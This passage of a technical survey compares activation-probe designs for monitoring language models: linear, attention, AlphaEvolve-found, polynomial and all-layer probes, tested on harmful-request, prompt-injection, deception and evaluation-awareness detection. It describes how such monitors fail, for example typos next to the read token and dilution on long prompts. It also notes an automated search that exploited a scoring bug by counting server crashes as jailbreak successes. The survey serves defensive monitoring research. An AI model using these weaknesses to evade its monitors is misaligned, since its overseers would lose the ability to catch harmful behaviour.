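Kramár and colleagues repeated their comparison on open datasets with Gemma-2-9B, again with 100 seeds per design. The tasks included judging ethical statements and sorting news by subject. For reference, they added results from an earlier study that used ordinary logistic regression, a linear probe.

| Design | Median AUROC | Virtue ethics | Justice | Technology news |
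|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, 10 heads | 0.983 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.983 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Rolling attention, 10 heads | 0.979 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Logistic regression (earlier study) | 0.951 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| The team's linear probe | 0.814 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The team's own linear probe scored far below the logistic regression. The researchers attribute the gap to learning rates, batch sizes and regularisation they had tuned for probes with at least 10 or 100 times as many parameters.

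Their published settings for the Gemini probes suggest how that could happen. They used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.003, so weight decay shrinks every weight by a fraction of 0.0001 × 0.003 at each step. Over 1,000 steps, that shrinks the weights by 0.03%, which is practically no regularisation. If the team used the same settings on the open datasets, some of which have only a few hundred examples, a linear probe with thousands of weights could easily fit chance patterns in the training set.

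The attention probe outscores the team's linear probe by 0.169 but outscores logistic regression by only 0.032. About four fifths of attention's apparent advantage on these datasets therefore came from a poor baseline. The remaining gap may partly reflect differences in setup, since the team didn't run the logistic regression itself.

Kramár and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of design matters about ten times as much as the seed on the open datasets depends on a weak baseline. They compare the 0.109 gap between designs, measured from the weak linear probe, with the 0.011 gained from the best seed. Measured from logistic regression, the gap is only about three times that gain.

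The same doubt applies to the 3.9 points on the Gemini data, where the team trained its linear probe with the same infrastructure and reported no separate logistic regression. Better training might have lowered the probe's 13.69% miss rate on short attacks. It would have helped much less on long prompts, where the averaging is the problem.

When a paper reports a weak linear baseline, the weakness may therefore come from its training settings. An easy task won't reveal the problem, as the technology news column shows. The simplest check is to fit a logistic regression on the same pooled activations, try several penalty strengths, and count only the proposed probe's improvement over the best result. This takes minutes for a single layer.

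In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) surveyed work on probes that predict whether a model's answer is reliable and found that 61% of the papers omitted strong supervised baselines. They also trained more than 2,000 such probes and found that more complex designs and different training settings did little to improve robustness to new data, although some training settings made linear probes much less robust.

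### What the penalty does

Regularisation matters because probes often have more weights than training examples. An activation of Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 entries, so a few hundred examples can almost always be separated perfectly, in infinitely many ways. The penalty determines which of these solutions the training finds. Logistic regression software usually minimises

½ Σ_j w_j² + C Σ_i loss_i

where the first sum runs over the weights and the second over the training examples. A small C means a strong penalty. This version, called L2, keeps all the weights small. The L1 version replaces the first term with Σ_j |w_j| and sets many weights to exactly zero, which suits SAE probes if only a few latents are relevant.

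The value of C can look unimportant when the test is easy. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), linear probes with an L2 penalty had an AUROC of at least 0.998, and unregularised probes on 20 or more principal components (the directions in which the training activations vary most) did about as well. The paper presents this as evidence that the deception signal is robust to regularisation, but AUROCs this close to 1 leave little room for regularisation to make a difference.

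Restricting the information available to a probe can clearly improve its performance on unfamiliar data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested probes on three deception datasets not used in training. With the right small subset of principal components, a probe came close to one trained directly on the test distribution. To find such components without the test data, they had a language model read the texts that activated each component most and least, then judge whether the component reflected deception in general. Probes on the highest-rated components closed 78% of the gap on a dataset about insider trading, but only 25% on one about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

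### Searching 2,500 designs automatically

AlphaEvolve automates probe design. It prompts a language model with the code of the best probes so far, trains and scores the new versions the model generates, and repeats the process with the most successful ones. Kramár and colleagues started the search from an ordinary attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. Training that many was practical because each probe reads only one layer, so the team could save the activations once and reuse them.

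The search minimised the largest of several weighted error rates. A 0.1% FPR on ordinary short prompts counted as much as a 0.5% FPR on long ones, a 3% FPR on harmless cybersecurity requests, or a 5% miss rate on attacks. Because only the largest weighted rate counted, lowering any of the others did not improve a candidate's score.

Early in the run, AlphaEvolve rediscovered MultiMax, with the addition of a learned weight for each head. The final design is more complicated:

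1. It normalises each activation and sends it through a small neural network, which gives a vector y_t.
2. For each head h, it computes the evidence a_h·y_t and multiplies it by a gate, ln(1 + exp(g_h·y_t)). The result is u_{h,t}.
3. It keeps the highest and the lowest value of u_{h,t} in the whole text, reversing the sign of the lowest.
4. It multiplies these values by learned weights and adds them up.

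The gate is always positive. It is 0.018 when g_h·y_t is −4 and 4.018 when it is +4, so evidence of 5 becomes 0.09 in the first case and 20.1 in the second. The probe can therefore score relevance and evidence separately, as attention does. Unlike attention weights, the gates don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a relevant token keeps its score however long the text is. During training, one term penalises large weights and another penalises heads for using similar directions.

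According to the paper, the search closed about half of the gap in test error between the attention probe and a perfect one. In the main results, however, error fell from 3.53% to 2.53%, which closes only 28% of the gap. The researchers note that the improvement was smaller than the search's progress suggested, and they think a large early drop came from lucky seeds. Luck can distort any such search. Even if 2,500 designs were equally good and their measured errors differed only by random noise, the best would look about 3.5 standard deviations better than average. Training each candidate with several seeds, as the team did, reduces the noise but doesn't remove this effect.

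The comparison also favours AlphaEvolve because its search used some long-context data to decide which designs to keep, although the probes themselves were trained only on short prompts. The team argues that this didn't contaminate the results much, because the final design also did well on the open datasets. But those datasets don't test long prompts, and on them the final design only tied with the attention probe it started from. The evidence that it outperforms ordinary attention therefore comes mainly from the kind of data that guided the search.

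Automated searches also exploit mistakes in the scoring. When the team used AlphaEvolve to improve its jailbreak prompts, some became so long that they crashed the server, and the scoring program counted the missing answers as successes. The researchers fixed this by counting these as failures. They recommend starting with short runs and tracking measures that the search doesn't optimise.

### Ten positive examples or fewer

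A developer may have thousands of harmless conversations but only a handful of harmful ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether the extra harmless examples help. They trained probes to detect spam emails with Gemma-2-9B and dishonest answers with Llama-3.3-70B. They used either equal numbers of positives and negatives or a few positives with many more negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). They also tested the spam probes on text messages, which were not in the training data.

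The table shows how the extra negatives changed the performance of the five best probes. Each cell gives the change in AUROC, followed by the percentage-point change in detection rate at an FPR of 1%.

| Test data | 1–10 positives | 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 / +9.3 | 0.000 / +1.5 |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055 / +3.4 | +0.007 / +4.1 |
| Spam text messages | +0.012 / −3.1 | −0.011 / −5.9 |

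A short calculation shows why the benefit shrinks. Suppose a probe uses the difference between the average positive and the average negative activation, and that activations in each class have variance σ². The error in the difference then has variance σ²/n₊ + σ²/n₋, and adding negatives reduces only the second term. With five examples of each class the variance is 0.4σ², and increasing the negatives to 1,750 cuts it to about 0.2σ². With 100 of each it is already 0.02σ², so there is little left to gain.

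The losses on text messages suggest that the source of the negatives matters. A probe trained on thousands of ordinary emails learns what ordinary emails look like, which may not help with texts. For a deployed monitor, the developer can reduce this mismatch by collecting negatives from the same traffic that the monitor will screen.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write extra spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way worked best for the five best probes, raising the AUROC by 0.026 and the detection rate by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Tripling worked best on average across all 13 designs. Performance generally fell at 10 or 20 times the original number, especially with very few real examples. Some of the generated emails were very similar, so the probes may have learned GPT-4o-mini's style.

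The probe types responded differently:

- **Linear probes** gained moderately from synthetic examples, and the benefit tapered off at the highest ratios.
- **SAE probes** kept improving even at 10 and 20 times.
- **Cosine similarity probes**, which compare a text's activation with the average of each class, got much worse. At 20 times, synthetic emails make up 95% of the positive average.
- **Attention probes** had a lower AUROC with many negatives, but often had high detection rates when trained on equal numbers.

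The last result may be partly due to class weights, which Tyagi and Heimersheim describe only for the linear and SAE probes. These weights make both classes count equally in the total loss. With five positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive gets a weight of 175.5 and each negative about 0.5. Without the weights, the negatives dominate training. Bakker and Louizos found that giving rare unsafe examples more weight substantially helped attention probes, so weighting might have helped here too.

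Class weights also complicate the comparison for linear probes. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept C at 1 in their main experiments. The losses have a total weight of 10 with five examples of each class, and 1,755 with five positives and 1,750 negatives. The penalty on large probe coefficients stays the same, so it is relatively much weaker in the second case. Some of the gain from extra negatives could therefore come from weaker regularisation. Choosing C separately for each training set would avoid this, but it requires additional positive examples, and a developer with only five can hardly spare any.

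In a test on the Qwen3 family, probes on larger models generally needed fewer positive examples, though the trend was uneven. A forum post, *testing few shot coup probes*, looked at how quickly probes improve with more real examples of a model's malicious behaviour, and found large differences between layers and between ways of averaging over tokens.

### Settings for each type of probe

These values are useful starting points, but none of the papers shows that they are best for other tasks.

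| Probe | Main settings | Values used |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Penalty, class weights | Tyagi and Heimersheim: L2, C = 1, balanced class weights; they also tried C from 0.001 to 10,000. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*: C chosen from 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 by cross-validation |
| Attention, one head | Learning rate, weight decay, when to stop | Tyagi and Heimersheim: learning rate 0.0005, no weight decay, at most 100 passes through the data |
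| Rolling attention | Heads, window, hidden layers, seeds | Kramár and colleagues: 10 heads, window of 10 tokens, two layers of width 100, learning rate 0.0001, 1,000 steps, 100 seeds |
| MLP | Width, depth, dropout | Khatri: one or three hidden layers of 256 units, dropout 0.1. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*: 256 units, dropout 0.3. Both: learning rate 0.001 |
| SAE | Number of latents, penalty | Tyagi and Heimersheim: 1,024 latents, L1, C = 1, balanced class weights |

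Dropout switches off a random share of the hidden units at each training step, so the probe can't rely too heavily on any one of them.

The same value of C can have different effects in different papers, because its effect depends on the scale of the activations. If the activations are ten times as large, the probe needs weights only a tenth as large to produce the same scores, and the L2 penalty is a hundred times smaller. Khatri rescaled each entry of the activations to a common range of variation before training, which removes most of this problem. On raw activations, a developer has to try values of C over several powers of ten.

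## Which layer and which token to read

Most single-layer probes read a layer near the middle of the model. In the early layers, a token's vector contains little information from the context, and in the last layers it increasingly serves to predict the next token. A property of the whole request, such as whether it is harmful, should therefore be easiest to read in between. Several models are exceptions to this rule of thumb.

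A probe on too early a layer may learn to detect something other than its target. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe on layer 16 separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.933, while a probe on layer 8 reached only 0.643. The layer-8 probe was better at telling two collections of harmless text apart (0.866), so it was largely detecting topic rather than harm.

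### How a layer sweep works

Designers usually find a layer with a sweep:

1. Run the model over the training texts and save the activations from every layer.
2. Set part of the training data aside.
3. Train one probe per layer on the rest.
4. Compare the probes on the data set aside, and pick a layer.
5. Measure the chosen probe on separate test data.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026) tested probes at different layers of six open models in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. The probes detect indirect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email, file or web page for an AI agent to read. Most layers scored close to 1.0 on the 20% of training data set aside for testing them, so the highest score was little help in choosing a layer. Kale and Vishwanath instead chose the layer nearest the middle among those within 0.005 of the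 highest score.

They then tested the probes in applications that were not in the training data. The middle layer was best for three models. For two others its AUROC was 0.04 below the best layer's, and for Qwen3.5-9B, whose best layers came early, it was 0.08 below.

A probe can also score well on held-out data from the same source by using a shortcut. On the standard test for injection probes, a classifier given seven numbers describing conversation position and text lengths, and no activations, reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. A layer sweep on such data may just select the layer that best represents position and length. Kale and Vishwanath reduced the problem by adding training examples from the same points in the conversation without the injection, along with harmless text in the attack's format.

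### Reading all the layers of a small model

A probe can also read every layer and learn how much weight to give each. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, tried this mainly on Llama-3.2-3B. Each token has 29 vectors of 3,072 numbers in this model, one from each of the 28 layers plus the embedding that enters the first layer. The probes first combine the token vectors within each layer into one summary vector, then combine the 29 summaries into a single vector for a linear classifier.

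The comparison covers three ways of condensing, each used for both stages. Direct pooling takes the mean or the maximum of each entry, so the only weights are the roughly 3,000 in the final classifier.

The scoring gate takes a weighted average. For token or layer i with vector x_i, it computes

s_i = tanh(w·x_i)

α_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

v = Σ_i α_i x_i

The probe has a separate weight vector w for each layer's tokens and one more for the layer summaries. These 30 vectors have 3,072 weights each, which makes 92,160 weights in total, or about 100,000 with the classifier.

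The tanh function keeps every s_i between −1 and 1, so one vector can have at most e² (about 7.4) times the weight of another. A single layer can therefore get at most 7.4 / (7.4 + 28) = 21% of the weight, and a single token among 500 at most 1.5%. On long prompts the gate is close to a plain average, and a short harmful passage would lose influence even faster than in Gemini's attention probe.

The third mechanism is a reduced form of the self-attention inside language models. It computes a query for every token, whereas an attention probe uses a single fixed query. To save computation, it shrinks each vector from 3,072 numbers to 96 before comparing tokens. Each of its 30 modules has four matrices of 3,072 × 96 weights, for a total of about 35 million.

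The next table gives F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. ToxicChat contains real users' prompts, and WildGuardMix is a larger mixture of harmful and harmless requests. For the third column of numbers, Meyoyan and Del Corro trained their probes only on WildGuardMix. The classifiers listed below the probes had various training sets.

| Classifier | Trained weights | ToxicChat | ToxicChat, trained on other data | WildGuardMix |
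|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pooling | 3,000 | 73.5 | 53.3 | 82.8 |
| Scoring gate | 100,000 | 80.5 | 64.8 | 86.0 |
| Reduced self-attention | 35 million | 84.5 | 72.9 | 88.6 |
| MULI (scores for the first output token) | 130,000 | 77.8 | – | 83.8 |
| ShieldHead (last layer of Llama-3.1-8B) | 91 million | – | 64.3 | – |
| ShieldHead (last layer of Gemma-2-27B) | 306 million | – | 67.7 | – |
| ToxicChat-T5 (separate model) | 780 million | 82.2 | – | – |
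| WildGuard (separate model) | 7 billion | – | 70.8 | 88.9 |

Self-attention did best of the three mechanisms in every column, and also on ToxicChat with two larger models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. It roughly matched the separate guard models. Its size hardly mattered, since versions with 18 to 283 million weights all had F1 scores between 82.8 and 84.5 on ToxicChat.

The results don't show that reading all the layers is better than reading one good layer. Direct pooling uses every layer but did worse than MULI, which uses only the model's scores for the first token of its answer. The ShieldHead probes read a single layer, but they also differ from Meyoyan and Del Corro's probes in model and design. A direct test would run the same self-attention probe on one layer at a time, but the paper doesn't include that test.

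One well-chosen layer can apparently be enough for some tasks. In the closest comparison, on sentiment classification, SentriLlama cuts the same 3B model off at a selected layer and trains a classifier there. It was slightly more accurate than the self-attention probe on two sets of film reviews (95.8% against 95.2%, and 95.9% against 95.4%), but less accurate at recognising emotions (82.2% against 87.7%).

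Meyoyan and Del Corro also looked at the weights the scoring gate gave each layer on ToxicChat. For toxic prompts, layers 17 to 28 got more than an even share, while for harmless prompts most of the weight went to the last two layers. Meyoyan and Del Corro conclude that the evidence is spread over many layers, but the gate could also be dividing its weight among near-copies of the same evidence, because neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream.

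Anthropic's all-layer linear probe for weapons requests gives each layer its own classifier weights. Direct pooling and the scoring gate instead blend the layers and apply one set of classifier weights to the result. On Llama-3.2-3B, a linear probe on all 29 summaries joined end to end would need 89,088 weights, slightly fewer than the scoring gate has, but Meyoyan and Del Corro don't test one. Kramár and colleagues don't test an all-layer probe in their Gemini study either, and they list this as a limitation.

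The self-attention probe is slower than the scoring gate. Processing a prompt and producing one token took 26 milliseconds without a probe, 31 with the scoring gate and 40 with the self-attention probe. The self-attention probe does about 1% as much arithmetic as the model, so most of its delay probably comes from running many small operations in sequence. Running a separate guard model first was slower than using either probe, at 88 milliseconds with ToxicChat-T5 and 123 with Llama Guard 3.

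### The best of 480 probes

Choosing a layer by its score on the test set tends to inflate that score. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) chose layers this way in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, a study of models' recognition that they are being tested. They trained 480 probes, one for each of six datasets at each of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B. For each dataset, they kept the layer with the highest AUROC on one benchmark, part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, and reported the AUROCs on that same benchmark. The highest was 0.829, at layer 24.

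A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that none of the probes detects anything. On m test prompts and n real ones, the AUROC of a useless probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of √((m + n + 1) / (12mn)). That is 0.041 for 100 prompts of each kind and 0.013 for 1,000 of each. If the probes' errors are independent, the best one will on average have these scores:

| Useless probes tried | Best AUROC, 100 prompts of each kind | Best AUROC, 1,000 of each kind |
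|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 80 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 480 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

Probes on neighbouring layers make similar mistakes, so picking the best of 80 layers inflates the result less than picking the best of 80 independent probes would. But the table accounts only for chance in which test prompts were drawn. If the two kinds of prompt also differ in format or subject, a meaningless direction can separate them well at some layer, and a larger test set won't prevent that.

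An AUROC of 0.829 is much too high to be due to chance, though it is probably somewhat inflated. The weakest of the six selected probes, at layer 71, had an AUROC of 0.642, which would be far less convincing on a test set of 200 prompts. Nguyen and colleagues tested a random direction only at layer 23, where they had their second-best probe, and it had an AUROC of 0.517. A fairer control would also have picked the best of 80 layers for the random direction.

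Of the selected probes, the layer-23 probe generalised best to other datasets and was kept for further work. This generalisation is better evidence that the probe detects something real than its AUROC of 0.816 on the benchmark used to select it.

### Just before the reasoning starts

Probes for evaluation awareness are hard to check because nobody knows which prompts a model has recognised as tests. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) addressed this by training Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its reply when it recognises a test. The trained model rarely mentions the test in its reasoning. The researchers then checked whether activations from before the sign could predict that it would appear.

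They built ten linear probes on the original model and tried each at 11 positions, from the first token of the user's message to the 16th token of the reply. For each probe and position, they chose the layer using prompts from other benchmarks. They labelled these prompts by whether the original model's reasoning mentioned a test. The chosen layers ranged from 2 to 63, in a model with layers numbered 0 to 63.

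Donnelly and colleagues identify the last token before the reasoning as the most informative position. By then the model has read the whole prompt but hasn't written anything. The best probe at this position had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four test sets.

None of the four datasets has an AUROC close to that median. The AUROC was 0.794 on ordinary chats and 0.850 on BBH, a set of reasoning questions, but only 0.512 and 0.527 on two datasets built to study evaluation awareness. The BBH result is also doubtful, because every prompt in that set starts with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

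The researchers also applied their layer selection to 12 neutral directions. At the same position, they took the 95th percentile of the neutral directions' AUROCs on each of the four test sets. The median of these percentiles was 0.692, so 0.661 is within the range that unrelated directions can reach. This is a much stricter test than comparing against the random direction at one layer.

Two other positions had slightly higher medians in the published results, 0.687 at the first token of the user's message and 0.662 over its last ten tokens. Activations at the first token can't depend on the rest of the message, so that score can only reflect how the message opens. The last-ten median is practically tied with 0.661. Two other methods, one that translates activations into likely words and one that answers questions about them, give better support for the position before the reasoning. Both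 also did best there, with medians of 0.717 and 0.632, although the researchers picked the best versions on the test sets.

Four of the ten probes came from pairs of prompts that state the setting explicitly, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and a version with a real user. These directions did not transfer, with medians between 0.45 and 0.56. All four scored below 0.5 on ordinary chats, although one reached 0.931 on BBH. Nguyen and colleagues' contrastive training examples also mention testing explicitly, so their probes may have the same weakness when a model has to infer from subtler cues that it is being tested.

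The evidence for reading near the start of the model's turn is clearer for prompt injections. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared token positions in two Qwen models in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. The signal of injection exposure was strongest and most consistent close to the marker that opens the assistant's turn. It could persist through the reasoning but weakened once the model had written its next tool call.

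### A typo next to the probe

Reading a single token makes a probe sensitive to small changes near that token. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tested this with typing errors on Llama-3.1-8B. At a false positive rate of 1%, a linear probe on the last token of the user's message detected 97.4% of malicious prompts. After an average of 3.3 small edits per message, such as a wrong letter in the last word, it detected 85.4%. Detection fell by only 0.9 percentage points for a linear probe on the average of the last 16 tokens.

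The difference arises because a typo changes the activation most at its own position. In the three models the researchers examined, a typo rotated that token's activation by 43 to 56 degrees, but about ten tokens later the effect was less than 15% as large. They therefore fixed the last-token probe by adding 30 neutral tokens after the message and reading the last of them. They ran these tokens in a separate branch of the computation, so the model's answer didn't change. This reduced the loss from 12 points to 0.6, while training the probe on text with typos instead reduced it to 3.7.

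Anthropic's suffix probe also reads a token added after the prompt, but its added text is a question to the model about harm. A neutral suffix can help just by moving the probe away from the error. Averaging helps less when errors occur throughout the message. With a typo in every second word, the 16-token average lost 4.5 points, and an MLP probe that averages over the whole message lost 16.8.

### Does the best layer stay the best?

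The best layer varies a lot between models, even for the same task. Among the eight models Dong and colleagues tested, it was layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B, layer 18 of 64 in Qwen3.5-27B and layer 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2. They picked these layers using the test data and call the choice descriptive. For a deployed probe, they recommend sweeping the layers on a small, separate calibration set.

The best layer also varies between datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests detectors of malicious prompts by holding out one dataset at a time. According to David and colleagues' summary of its layer sweep on Llama-3.1-8B, layers 27 and 31 both reached about 82% accuracy at the fifth token from the end, and no layer was best on every dataset. The sweep started at layer 19 of 32, so we can't tell whether the middle layers would have done better. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), which tests similar probes,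 also reads layer 31 in its Llama model.

Among reasonable layers, the choice of layer may matter less than the choice of training data. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 deception probes with different combinations of settings. On Gemma-2-9B, the layer explained 2.7% of the variation in AUROC, the choice of tokens explained 0.6%, and the wording of the honest and dishonest instructions used in training explained 70.6%. The results on Llama-3.3-70B were similar, at 5.8% for layer, 0.3% for tokens and 71.0% for wording. On Gemma, however, the researchers compared only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42. Including an early layer would probably have increased the variation explained by layer.

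The next table compares how researchers chose their layers. Some papers count layers from 0 and others from 1.

| Study and target | Layer | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues, high stakes | 31 of 80 | Cross-validation |
| Kale and Vishwanath, prompt injection | Near the middle | Training data set aside, with near-ties going to the middle |
| Dong and colleagues, prompt injection | Varies by model, from 2 of 32 upwards | Highest AUROC on the test data |
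| David and colleagues, malicious prompts | The last of 32 | Default from earlier work |
| Natarajan and colleagues, deception | 20 of 42 | Fixed after comparing three layers |
| *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, deception | From 8 of 26 to 33 of 34 | Highest AUROC, leaving out the first 30% of layers |
| Nguyen and colleagues, evaluation awareness | 23 or 24 of 80 for the four best probes | Highest AUROC on the benchmark used for the reported result |
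| Donnelly and colleagues, evaluation awareness | 2 to 63 of 64 | Labels from other benchmarks, separately for each position |

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* also estimates how precisely a sweep can locate the best layer. For the largest Gemma 3 model, resampling the data put the best layer at 26 of 62, with a 95% interval from layer 9 to layer 61. The intervals for the three smaller models were similarly wide. When nearly every layer separates the familiar data almost perfectly, a layer's top score on that data is little evidence that it will do best on new data.

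Switching to the best layer for the new data didn't help the deception probes either. The paper trained probes on one kind of deception and tested them on others, using three kinds: false answers to factual questions, deceptive role-play, and answers that contradict the model's own beliefs. When each probe read the layer that was best for its training data, the mean AUROC on the other kinds was 0.711 for the 12B model and 0.602 for the 27B model. When the probes were retrained on the same data at the layer that was best for the new kind, it fell to 0.663 and 0.574. The probes had learned features that didn't carry over, and changing the layer couldn't make up for the lack of training examples of the new kind.

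## Polynomial and MLP probes: when a straight boundary is not enough

Linear probes work because language models seem to store many concepts as directions in activation space. The general claim that they do so is the linear representation hypothesis. In the version given by *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), every concept has its own vector, and an activation is the sum of the vectors of all the concepts present:

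h = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n

If the concept "this text is in French" always adds the same vector to the activations, a weighted sum of the activations can detect it, as long as the vectors for other concepts don't overlap with it too much. According to *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), the log-odds that a text is French should be a linear function of its representation, as logistic regression assumes. An MLP probe on the same activations should then perform almost no better than a linear probe.

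*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong one, in which all or nearly all are. Only the strong version gives a designer reason to expect that "harmful request" is a direction, and only if harmfulness counts as a single feature rather than a combination of several. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that such claims are well defined only for a particular model, location, definition of the feature and dataset. A designer therefore has to test for each monitor whether the feature is approximately a direction.

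### Harm when exactly one feature is present

A linear probe can fail to detect a combination of two concepts even if the model stores each of them as a direction. Suppose an AI agent receives requests that include an instruction to either disable or run a safety check. Feature a is 1 if the instruction is to disable the check and 0 if it is to run it. Feature b is 1 if the user tells the agent to ignore that instruction and 0 otherwise.

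| Request | a | b | Harmful? | a + b − 2ab − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the safety check | 0 | 0 | No | −0.5 |
| Disable the safety check | 1 | 0 | Yes | +0.5 |
| Ignore the instruction to run the safety check | 0 | 1 | Yes | +0.5 |
| Ignore the instruction to disable the safety check | 1 | 1 | No | −0.5 |

A linear probe computes w_a a + w_b b + c. The two harmless requests score c and w_a + w_b + c. Both scores must be negative, so their sum, w_a + w_b + 2c, must be negative. The two harmful requests score w_a + c and w_b + c. Both scores must be positive, but their sum is also w_a + w_b + 2c, so no choice of weights works. Adding the product ab solves the problem, as the last column shows.

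The model may also compute the combination itself. If one of its layers adds a vector for "exactly one of the two" to the residual stream, a linear probe on a later layer is enough. A curved boundary helps only when the monitor needs a combination that the model hasn't already stored as a direction in the layer the probe reads.

### Adding products cheaply

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extended the linear probe with products of this kind. Their truncated polynomial classifier takes a prompt's average activation z and computes

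s_n(z) = w₀ + w₁·z + Σ_k Σ_r λ_{k,r} (u_{k,r}·z)^k, with k from 2 to n and r from 1 to R

The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. The k = 2 terms cover products of two activation entries, the k = 3 terms cover products of three, and so on up to five.

There are too many possible products to give each its own weight. An activation in Gemma-3-27B has 5,376 entries, so a separate weight for every pair would take 29 million weights, and one for every triple 155 billion. The formula instead uses R = 64 directions u for each degree k and raises each dot product u·z to the k-th power. Expanding (u·z)², for example, gives every pair of entries, with weights determined by u. Each degree then needs about 344,000 weights, and the full classifier has 1.38 million.

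The safety-check example needs only one direction. If u·z = a − b and λ = 1, the second-degree term is (a − b)², which is 1 if exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise. On real data, a single direction per degree did not reliably improve on the linear probe. Results were fairly stable between 32 and 256 directions.

Oldfield and colleagues train the terms one degree at a time:

1. Fit a logistic regression, which gives w₀ and w₁.
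2. Freeze those weights, add the second-degree term, and train only its λ and u to reduce the cross-entropy loss of the combined score.
3. Freeze that term as well and repeat for the third, fourth and fifth degrees.

Each new term is trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones, so the operator can stop at any degree and still have a working classifier. When the team trained all the terms together, the classifier was unreliable if stopped early, because training had optimized only the full sum.

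Averaging the activations before applying a polynomial probe may cause problems on long prompts. If a feature is present on 2% of the tokens, the average contains 0.02 times its vector. The feature's contribution is then 0.0004 of full strength in a second-degree term and about three billionths in a fifth-degree term. As prompts get longer, the higher-degree terms would therefore fade even faster than the signal in the mean-pooled linear probe that failed on Gemini's long prompts.

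### Stopping early on easy prompts

The polynomial can also act as a cascade. After each degree, the classifier converts the score so far into a probability p. It stops if p is at most τ or at least 1 − τ, and otherwise adds the next term. With τ = 0.5, it always stops after the linear probe. In the paper's made-up example, a question about building a bomb gets scores of −0.12, 0.62 and 1.39 after the first three degrees, which give probabilities of 0.47, 0.65 and 0.80. With τ = 0.2, the classifier would stop after the third degree and flag the prompt.

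On Gemma, Oldfield and colleagues found that medium to high values of τ often matched the full polynomial with only slightly more computation than the linear probe. The increase is slight only in comparison with the full polynomial, because each extra degree takes about 64 times as much computation as the linear probe. Sending just 2% of prompts on to the second degree more than doubles the average computation. But even the full polynomial has only 0.005% as many parameters as Gemma and runs once per prompt, so stopping early saves little computation overall. It would save much more in a cascade that ends with a language model, an extension the team suggests.

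As in other cascades, later stages can't correct a confident early mistake.

### Small gains, and one model without any

The main comparison used WildGuardMix, with about 87,000 prompts for training and validation and 1,725 for testing. Many of the prompts are adversarial. Oldfield and colleagues tuned each type of probe separately, trained it with five seeds, and gave the MLP about as many weights as the polynomial. The bilinear probe in the table uses only pairwise products and has about a quarter as many weights.

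| Model | Linear, test F1 | Bilinear | MLP | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe beat the MLP on all four models, but by at most 0.7 points, and two of the leads amount to only a few test prompts. Compared with the linear probe on Qwen3's test set, the polynomial gained almost nothing and the MLP did slightly worse. But on Qwen3's validation prompts, which came from the same collection as the training prompts, the polynomial led the linear probe by 1.85 points. Its higher-order terms had learned patterns that held for the training collection but barely helped on the test set.

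Even the gain on Llama depends on the layer. The main comparison chose between layers 16 and 20, but the paper also includes a wider sweep:

| Layer of Llama-3.2-3B | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, test F1 | 84.47 | 84.49 | 84.62 | 83.18 | 82.79 | 82.67 |
| Polynomial, test F1 | 84.42 | 84.77 | 84.78 | 84.48 | 83.83 | 83.60 |

At layer 16, the polynomial probe scores 1.3 points higher than the linear probe. Moving the linear probe to layer 12 improves it by 1.4 points without adding weights, and layer 12 also has better validation scores. At that layer, the polynomial probe leads by only 0.16 points. In this model, the higher-order terms mostly recover information that a linear probe could have read a few layers earlier.

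Better pooling may improve a probe more than a curved boundary does. Meyoyan and Del Corro's self-attention probe, which also read Llama-3.2-3B, had an F1 score of 88.6 on WildGuardMix, about four points above the polynomial probe. The two studies differ in other ways, so this comparison is only rough.

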